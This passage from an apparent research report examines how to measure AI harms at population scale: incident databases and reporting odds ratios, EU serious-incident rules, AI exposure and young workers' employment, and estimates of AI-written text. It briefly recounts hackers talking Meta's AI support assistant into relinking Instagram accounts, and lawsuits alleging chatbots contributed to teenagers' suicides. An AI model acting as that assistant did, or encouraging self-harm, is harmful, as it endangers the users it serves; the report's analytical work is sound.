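Going by the number of entries, the problem grew almost tenfold. The usage estimate implies that inadequate replies rose by about two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. This estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues' simulation gave a probability of only 59 per cent that use had risen while the risk per conversation had not risen. Even so, a count of entries alone could not have separated the two trends.

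The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, but ChatGPT also has very many users. If every provider published its usage rates on the same basis, incidents could be compared relative to use.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators also rely on voluntary reports but can use them to detect problems with single products. *SurVigilance* (2025) describes some of the main collections, including one maintained by the US Food and Drug Administration and one by the World Health Organization. Each report links a drug to a suspected side effect. Analysts look for drugs with an unusual mix of reports, often using the reporting odds ratio, one of the measures in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026).

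Suppose a regulator has received these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The odds that a report about drug X concerns liver injury are 40/960, or about 0.042. For the other drugs they are 1,000/99,000, or about 0.010. The reporting odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 4.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 5.7. Liver injury therefore makes up an unusually large share of the reports about drug X, which gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

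The calculation does not require the number of people who took the drug. If sales of drug X doubled, and both kinds of report about it doubled too, the ratio would stay at 4.1. But if a newspaper story doubled the reports of liver injury and no others, the ratio would double although the drug had not changed. The ratio also does not estimate how many injuries the drug caused, and it is unreliable when the numbers are very small. For a related measure, *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) shows that one report where analysts expected 0.001 gives the same ratio as 100 reports where they expected 0.1, but is much weaker evidence.

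To use this method for AI, analysts would first need to know the model version. A drug's name normally identifies a fixed active ingredient, but Atherton and McGregor warn that an AI system may change substantially while keeping its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack activity logs and system details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report template that includes the model's name and version.

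Analysts would also need a comparison group of reports about other models, from the same channel, covering minor problems as well as serious ones. The AI Incident Database deliberately leaves out ordinary errors, so it has few reports for comparison. Suppose 30 of its 1,460 incidents concerned one model and 3 of those involved self-harm, compared with 40 of the remaining 1,430. The ratio would be about 3.9, almost the same as for drug X, but the confidence interval would run from 1.1 to 13. To turn a signal into a rate of harm, analysts would also need to know how much people used each version and roughly what proportion of harms they reported.

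Even with better records, this method would not reveal a harm that every model causes equally, as models A, B and C did in the earlier example. If their users reported problems in the same way, the odds ratio for each would be 1. The method is better suited to finding an unusually harmful version, such as an update that makes a chatbot more likely to encourage delusions.

### Serious incidents in EU law

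The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
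- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most population-scale harms fall outside this list. A company that lawfully cuts its staff because AI can do their work has not caused any of the four outcomes. If it used AI to choose whom to dismiss and the choice was discriminatory, the third might apply, but the report would be about the discrimination, not the fall in employment. A chatbot's false medical advice could lead to a reportable death, but a gradual decline in trust or in the quality of reference works would not qualify. Concentrated economic power probably would not either, unless a company gained or used it in a way that breached someone's fundamental rights.

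Even where the definition applies, a small effect can go unreported. If a model's health advice slightly raised the death rate among millions of users, each additional death would be a serious incident, but nobody could tell which deaths were additional. The open problems listed by Sidhu and colleagues include how to count an incident when the harm from one model is spread across many people or separate deployments.

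The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses the lack of records. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, providers that sign accept that they need to track information relevant to serious incidents, at the level of the model, before an incident happens. By the time they learn of one, the information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. They also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report it.

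Records of this kind could show which model version was involved in a particular case. But outside researchers may not benefit, because the reports go to authorities that, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, have no mandate to combine or publish them.

### Mechanisms and individual claims

Incident records are much better at showing how a harm happens than how often. In April 2026, for example, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link them to new email addresses. A test of the model's answers alone might have missed the danger, which came from the assistant's power to change accounts. Engineers can learn what to fix from just one well-documented case like this. Such a case also provides the kind of causal explanation that Berman and colleagues found missing from lists of social impacts.

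Individual cases can also support legal claims. Mengesha and colleagues describe lawsuits that followed the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, many over thousands of messages. The lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the users' mental health problems.

Attribution is easier here than for a harm spread across a population, because there is an identified person, a known product and often a transcript. If the provider kept the right records, it can tell which version produced each reply. The family can also point to a specific alternative, such as a version that would have ended the conversation or directed the user to a crisis line. But a court still has to decide whether the person would have died anyway. The transcript may not settle this, since the person may have turned to the chatbot because they were already suicidal.

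In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers' mental health. A settlement can compensate families without establishing what caused a death. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged when a company settles without admitting it.

A court's finding that a chatbot caused a death would apply only to that death. Incident databases record harms, so they omit the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. If a model contributed to ten deaths and prevented twenty, all ten families might have valid claims, yet withdrawing the model would lead to ten more deaths overall if its users had no other source of help.

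## Measuring effects on employment

An incident database will not record a job that an employer never advertises, but the missing job still reduces total employment, which governments and payroll companies measure regularly. Employment is therefore a good test of ecological measurement, which relates outcomes in whole groups to the groups' use of AI. Employment records seldom show who used AI, so researchers estimate how much AI matters to each occupation and check whether the occupations it matters to most have done worse than the rest.

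### How exposure measures work

An exposure measure scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, or by how much people already use AI for that work. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues created a common one by rating the tasks in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. As Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would require additional software. Suppose an office job has 20 equally important tasks, and a model alone could halve the time for six of them and, with extra software, for another eight. The job's score is (6 + 8 × 0.5)/20, or 0.5.

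That score is a judgement about what is technically possible, whether or not anyone uses AI for the work. An alternative from Anthropic starts with the same ratings but counts a feasible task only if enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. If people in the office job used Claude for only four of the 20 tasks, handing over two and doing two with Claude, and all 20 took equally long, the score would be (2 + 2 × 0.5)/20, or 0.15. Meng and Chen point out that Anthropic's measure is not independent of the Eloundou ratings, because it uses them as a filter.

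Measures developed separately also agree fairly well. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares the Eloundou scores with an older index across 889 occupations and reports a correlation of 0.85. But workers in an occupation with a high score may still make little use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports, from a survey of workers, that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, while at least half use it in only 40 per cent of occupations.

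Most exposure scores also stay fixed while jobs change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored each of 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure was lower from late 2023 than before. About 52 per cent of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, and about 39 per cent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. If a firm rewrites a junior analyst's job so that the analyst checks a model's output, the occupation's score and headcount stay the same, and a study of employment will find no effect.

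None of these scores measures exposure to a particular model. The Eloundou ratings describe language models in general. Anthropic's data cover only Claude, but researchers use them to represent AI as a whole, so an occupation whose members all prefer ChatGPT could get a misleadingly low score.

### The gap among young workers

Researchers can group occupations by their scores and compare how employment in each group has changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The less exposed occupations serve as the counterfactual, which assumes that employment in the more exposed ones would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

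Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

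Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

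The 19 per cent shortfall does not mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of these jobs, because workers changing occupations can also produce a shortfall. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers in this age group were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If five of those 57 had moved to less exposed occupations, employment would have fallen by 9 per cent in the more exposed group and risen by 12 per cent in the less exposed group. Employment in the more exposed group would then have fallen 18 per cent relative to the other group, with everyone still in work. Total employment in the age group actually fell by 1.9 per cent.

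The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little, although the records omit bonuses and shares.

Employment effects also seem to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's Economic Index to distinguish occupations in which people mostly have Claude do tasks for them (automated use) from those in which they mostly work with Claude on tasks (collaborative use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. This association weakened with age. Collaborative use was not associated with a similar decline, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

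Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their findings are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect of AI. Occupations that AI can help with differ from others in many ways, and any of these differences might explain the gap.

### Rival explanations

To check some of the alternatives, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms they could follow from 2018. They then repeated the comparison, adjusting for other characteristics of the occupations. The results below are for workers aged 22 to 25, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

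| Characteristics taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In this comparison they explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the later increases affected office work. In a different study, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a 12.4 per cent relative decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of it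 to monetary policy.

Remote work could also hurt young people if firms become less willing to train staff they rarely meet. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found the link. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

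Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap, but it isn't clear that researchers should do it. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few occupations with similar shares of graduates to compare.

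The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. A return to normal after the pandemic boom would explain about 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17, which took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

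Gaps like this one have appeared without generative AI. Meng and Chen used public records for 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. Relative to the older group, young people's employment in exposed industries fell about 16 per cent more than their employment elsewhere. With the same classification, the figure is about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18 per cent for 2008–09. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and do not seem to have done so recently. The earlier gaps don't rule out AI as a cause this time.

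The size of the gap also depends on the data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. Their results differ most for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

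AI probably explains some of the gap, since it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would mainly affect the occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. But the estimates do not show whether AI explains most of the gap or only a small part.

### The ecological fallacy

Even if nothing else had affected the exposed occupations, comparing occupations could still lead to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern found among groups also holds among the individuals in them. A drop in hiring of young people across exposed occupations would not establish that the employers using AI were the ones that stopped hiring.

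An occupation exposed to AI might have 1,000 young workers, half of them at firms that use AI. If those firms keep all 500 and the other firms lose 200, a researcher who has figures only for the whole occupation will see a fall of 20 per cent and may blame AI, even though all the losses were at firms that don't use it.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbot use to monthly Danish administrative records. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, and workplaces that promoted chatbots with others. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in either comparison, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, according to RFBerlin's summary of the paper.

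Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but the fall is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. A study published by RFBerlin concludes that firms' adoption of AI did not drive the fall. If the same is true in the United States, much of the 19 per cent shortfall there has some other cause.

The Danish comparison supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. The records end in December 2024, when models were much weaker and the American gap was smaller. The comparison also understates the effect of chatbot use, because 41 per cent of workers used chatbots even where the employer took no active steps. In a second paper from 2026, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen put the difference in use between encouraging workplaces and others at 30 to 35 percentage points, so comparing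 them would show only about a third of the effect of going from no use to universal use.

A comparison of firms can also miss the effects of one firm's AI use on other firms. In the imaginary occupation, the firms without AI might have lost 200 workers because the firms with AI had taken their customers. AI would then have caused all the losses, even though they all occurred at firms that did not use it. Figures for the whole occupation include such spillovers but cannot show which firms caused them.

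Other studies of individual firms have had mixed results. Meng and Chen cite one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in which US firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and another in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. ADP's data do not identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. But this also compares groups, and the heavy users in a state may work for different employers from those that stopped hiring.

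### Null results and missing jobs

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found no clear effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations at greatest risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found a broadly stable labour market.

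This is consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 were less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if the entire 19 per cent shortfall consisted of jobs lost to AI, it would be only about 1 per cent of the workforce.

In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a much larger figure. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations think the gap comes from people firms never hired, and they name AI as a possible cause.

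The counterfactual here is a continuation of the old trend, so the 1.5 million shortfall includes the effects of everything that has changed since the pandemic. The shortfall also depends on the slope of the trend. For a group of 50 million jobs, overestimating the trend's growth by half a percentage point a year would create a shortfall of about 1.5 million in six years, even if AI had no effect.

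Slower hiring may not raise the overall unemployment rate much, because people who already have jobs keep them. The effect is easier to see among people looking for their first job. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. That rise, too, could have several causes.

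### How much job loss the null results leave possible

A null result is reassuring only if the study would have detected an effect large enough to matter. Meng and Chen examine how much job loss a null result can rule out, given how much people actually use AI.

One starting point for measuring effects on employment is the time that AI saves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses a regular survey of US workers to estimate that generative AI saved 1.8 per cent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Workers save roughly 0.36 hours for each hour in which they use AI.

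Meng and Chen then define an extreme case, "full conversion", in which all the time saved reduces employment and none goes to other tasks or extra output. In this case, if people in one occupation spent 10 per cent of their working time with AI and people in another spent none, employment in the first would fall by about 3.6 per cent relative to the second. The benchmark is therefore a 0.36 per cent relative fall in employment for each percentage point of working time spent with AI.

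They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using a monthly government survey of households from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval −5.0 to +7.6 per cent). To convert the worst case in that interval to the benchmark's units, they in effect divided it by the estimated difference in AI time between the two groups, which gives an upper bound of 0.39.

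The data do not exclude full conversion, because the bound of 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36. Full conversion would have lowered employment in the more exposed group by about 4.6 per cent relative to the others, and the interval extends to a fall of 5.0 per cent. The data are therefore compatible both with AI having eliminated no jobs and with employers having turned every hour saved into job losses. A second re-estimate, of a comparison by Chandar, gives a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35, so it does not exclude full conversion either.

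The calculation needs strong assumptions:

- employment responds equally, per hour of AI use, in every occupation
- time spent with AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure score
- the workers in the time survey resemble those in the employment data
- AI use in one occupation does not affect employment in another
- nothing else has affected the more exposed occupations differently

Some of these are doubtful. For instance, when people who cannot find exposed jobs take less exposed ones, the measured gap overstates the loss. Meng and Chen also made several choices after they knew the results. One version, which removed an earlier trend, appeared to exclude full conversion when they calculated the interval from 499 random resamples of the data, but not when they used almost two million. The small difference between 0.39 and 0.36 therefore matters less than the width of the interval, which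 includes very different effects.

Job losses could also exceed the full-conversion estimate. Employers might cut more jobs than the time savings justify, perhaps because they expect better models soon. The survey also relies on workers reporting their own use of AI, so it can miss work that software does with no employee involved.

### From all models to one

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the job losses from a single model. If AI saves 1.8 per cent of work hours, all of that saving turns into job losses, and one model accounts for 30 per cent of AI use, that model would eliminate about 0.5 per cent of jobs (0.018 × 0.3). In an economy with 160 million jobs, that would be roughly 860,000. With the 2026 figure for time savings, it would be about 0.65 per cent of jobs.

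The true share is probably much smaller, because most saved time does not become job losses. In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks at work. Even the extreme figure is too small for the employment data to detect. If employment in more and less exposed occupations would differ by 4.6 per cent when all the time saved with all models became job losses, 30 per cent of that gap is about 1.4 per cent, while the confidence interval extends 6.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

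To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1.4 per cent, researchers would need a standard error about six or seven times smaller, which would normally take around 40 times as much independent data. Interviewing more people would not be enough, because Meng and Chen's interval reflects how differently employment changed across 207 groups of occupations, and researchers cannot obtain thousands more occupations.

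The effect would be easier to detect if it fell on a small group. If all of the model's 0.5 per cent were jobs for people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations, that group would have lost more than 9 per cent of its jobs. That is larger than the margin of error of the simplest payroll estimate, which is about 7 percentage points. But researchers would observe only the total loss from all models, and would still need a way to estimate this model's share.

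Comparing occupations can divide the effect among models only if the models' shares of use differ between occupations. If A, B and C each had the same share in every occupation, the occupations most exposed to A would also be the most exposed to B and C, and even perfect employment records could not separate their effects. The 30 per cent in the calculation comes from market share, and the employment data neither support nor contradict it. Where shares do differ, for example because programmers prefer one model and translators another, the occupations also differ in other ways that may affect employment.

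The effects that matter most for a provider's decisions are even smaller. If the provider withdrew the model and 90 per cent of its use moved to equally capable rivals, the removal effect would be about 0.05 per cent of employment. If a new version saved a tenth more time than the old one, and all the extra time saved led to job losses, the version effect would also be about 0.05 per cent. Each effect is roughly a hundredth of the uncertainty in the comparison of occupations.

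### Linking employers, workers and models

Much of this imprecision arises because occupational averages mix employers that use a model heavily with employers that hardly use it. Suppose a firm uses only model A and saves 1.8 per cent of its hours. If the firm reduced employment by all the hours it saved, its employment would fall by 1.8 per cent, more than three times the 0.5 per cent fall that A would account for in the whole economy.

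Records that identified each employer's model would therefore help a great deal. If employment growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, the usual rule of thumb (16/*d*²) implies that detecting a 1.8-point difference between firms that use A and similar firms that use no AI would take about 2,000 firms in each group. National records cover enough firms for that. But if A saved a tenth more time than B, the difference between their customers would be 0.18 points, and detecting it would take about 200,000 firms in each group.

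Different organisations hold the necessary information. Employers and governments know whom firms hired, whom they replaced and who left. Surveys can show which workers use AI and for what. Providers know which business customers used which version of a model, how much and when. Denmark has linked employment records to a survey of workers, but not to providers' records. A statistical office could link all three sources confidentially and publish only aggregated results.

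Linked records could show whether a firm stopped replacing junior staff before or after it began using a model. This is why Meng and Chen call for measuring AI use before the hiring decision. Researchers could also check whether hiring changed when a firm's supplier moved it to a new version. That would come closer to measuring the effect of a version change than any comparison of occupations, because the firm, its staff and its line of business would stay the same.

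The provider's records would still be incomplete. Many firms use several models, or buy one inside another company's software, and employees use personal accounts that their employer does not know about. Firms also choose whether and when to adopt AI. A company short of money may buy a model to cut staff, and one growing quickly may buy the same model because it cannot hire fast enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI, before they adopt it.

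Better records of each firm would not remove the problem of spillovers either. If firms that use A grow by taking work from firms that do not, comparing the two groups treats the rivals' losses as if they would have happened without A, and A may appear to create jobs when it has only moved them. Researchers could look for this by comparing whole industries or local labour markets where many employers use A with others where few do. They would then need enough separate markets and would again have to explain why employers in some markets chose A and those in others did not.

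## Measuring effects on writing, reading and public knowledge

Nobody publishes a monthly figure for what the public knows, comparable to the job counts from statistical offices. People who fear that AI will degrade public knowledge ("epistemic degradation") may mean at least four different things, and each needs its own indicator.

| Possible meaning | An indicator | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
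| Less accurate beliefs | Share of correct answers when a survey puts the same factual questions to a new random sample each year | Schools, news and politics also change the answers |
| Less variety | How often two people writing on the same subject express the same idea | People may agree because the idea is right |
| Weaker shared sources | New posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, or edits to Wikipedia | People may be getting equally good help elsewhere |
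| Misplaced trust | How often people accept a source's wrong answers and reject its right ones | People may check more carefully when they know they are in a test |

The last indicator must measure both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because someone could avoid the first error by believing nothing and the second by believing everything. A general fall in trust could therefore be good or bad.

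Much of the research measures the share of text that AI wrote or edited, which is easier than measuring harm. Like the exposure scores for occupations, this share shows where AI could have an effect, but not whether the effect is harmful. For example, an abstract that a chatbot has edited may inform readers better than the original.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

A change in word use is easy to see across a million abstracts, even though a single edited abstract may give no sign that its author used AI. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that became unexpectedly common after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 10 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

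*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses the word "these" to explain the method. In December 2025, 50 per cent of the abstracts in the paper's collection contained the word, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 per cent. AI must therefore have added the word to at least 17 per cent of abstracts.

That bound is too low, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let *β* be the share of abstracts written with AI, *p* the share of unaided abstracts that contain the word, and *r* the share of AI-assisted ones that do. The observed share is then *q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βr*. Nobody can observe *r*, but it cannot exceed 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). For "these", this gives 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent.

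Holzwarth and colleagues then counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set of marker words. With a large enough set, almost every AI-assisted paper contains one, so *r* is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. If the set is too large, almost every unaided paper contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They tried many sets, discarded those that gave unstable estimates and took the highest remaining bound. In simulations, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

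AI helped write an estimated 89 per cent of full biomedical papers and 68 per cent of abstracts in December 2025. These figures include papers in which AI helped with any part, perhaps only one paragraph, so they do not mean that AI wrote 89 per cent of the text. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. For all of 2025, it was 37 per cent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for those from elsewhere.

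The largest uncertainty is how often scientists would use these words without AI. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that nobody has been able to observe this since November 2022. People may pick up words that chatbots use often from reading, which would inflate the estimate, or delete "delve" because it looks suspicious, which would lower it. If the true baseline for "these" had risen to 38 per cent, the bound would be 19 per cent instead of 25.

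Weixin Liang and colleagues use a different method that treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI sentences. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers measure how often each word appears in human sentences from before ChatGPT and in sentences they generate with a model. They then find the proportion of AI sentences that makes the words in the real collection most likely. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences, 5 per cent of AI sentences and 2 per cent of a journal's sentences. The full method combines many words, but this word alone would give an estimate that AI wrote a quarter of the journal's sentences, (2 − 1)/(5 − 1).

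This gives a direct estimate instead of a lower bound, but the estimate depends on which AI-written sentences researchers choose for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two groups estimated 18 and 35 per cent for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 because they used different models and prompts. The method also needs new examples whenever the writing style of models changes.

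The method also works outside science. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied it to complaints that consumers sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated share of LLM-assisted text was 1.5 per cent before ChatGPT, which must be error, and 17.7 per cent in August 2024.

Other researchers run a detector on each text and count how many it flags as AI-generated. Detectors used to be unreliable, but the best are now very accurate on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Human text that a model has edited is harder to classify.

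Studies of the whole web have used cheaper detectors and have to allow for their errors. If a detector catches half of all AI pages, wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones and flags 12 per cent of all pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 22 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made a more elaborate correction of this kind and estimated that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center figure of 10 per cent for July. Both studies used the detector Open Pangram, but Pew counted the English pages it flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues covered all languages and corrected for missed pages. Pew's figure also includes many old pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release,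 the share was more than a third, according to *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026).

The share of web pages that contain AI text differs from the share of AI text in what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as small-business sites, but on only 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central sites. In newspapers, where more is at stake, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimated that about 9 per cent of articles from summer 2025 were partly or fully AI-generated. Only 4 per cent disclosed this in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, so readers who wanted to trust such articles less would seldom have known which they were.

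### Whether writing style identifies the model

Text may carry traces of the model that produced it, unlike employment figures, which don't show which model an employer used. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that could tell the output of five chatbots apart 97.1 per cent of the time. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, which means much of the signal came from word choice. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) shows that models trained on exactly the same data can also be told apart, even when only the random starting point differed.

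These conditions are favourable because a model wrote the whole text and the classifier was trained on other examples of that model's output. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise five model families. Its accuracy was 99.7 per cent on versions and kinds of writing in its training data, 84 per cent on new versions, and 74 per cent when both were new.

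Desai and colleagues tested whether models can name the source of a text without special training. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better, but it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. Word habits can therefore help to estimate each company's share of a collection of texts, but not yet the share written by a particular new version, which is needed to estimate that version's effect.

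Detectors can misidentify even the company whose model wrote a text. The strongest detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output. If Claude wrote 20 of 100 articles and Kimi K3 wrote 10, a detector that attributed 98 per cent of the Claude articles and 90 per cent of the Kimi K3 articles to Claude would count about 29 as Claude's. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the error rates, but those change with every release.

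Edited text is even harder to attribute to a model. For *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four families polish real scientific abstracts, and classifiers then identified the right family only about 60 per cent of the time. They also tried to estimate how much each model had influenced real abstracts by finding the mix of human and model word frequencies that best matched the observed ones. Text resembling GPT-3.5's first increased and then declined, as one would expect. But the results depended on which words they analysed, and fluctuated more when they used a list of very common words.

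Even a reliable estimate of the share of text a model wrote would not measure the effects of that text. If Claude had written 30 per cent of the articles in a journal, it would not follow that 30 per cent of the journal's errors came from Claude, or that without Claude the authors would have written without AI.

### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and news sites

Chatbots got much of their information from sites where people answer questions in public. If users ask a chatbot instead, the answer helps only the person who asked, and nobody else can find or correct it.

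The best evidence of such a shift comes from Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its activity with that of similar Russian- and Chinese-language sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. Posting fell by a similar amount among experienced and inexperienced users, and the quality of posts, as measured by other users' votes, changed little, so chatbots had replaced more than the trivial questions.

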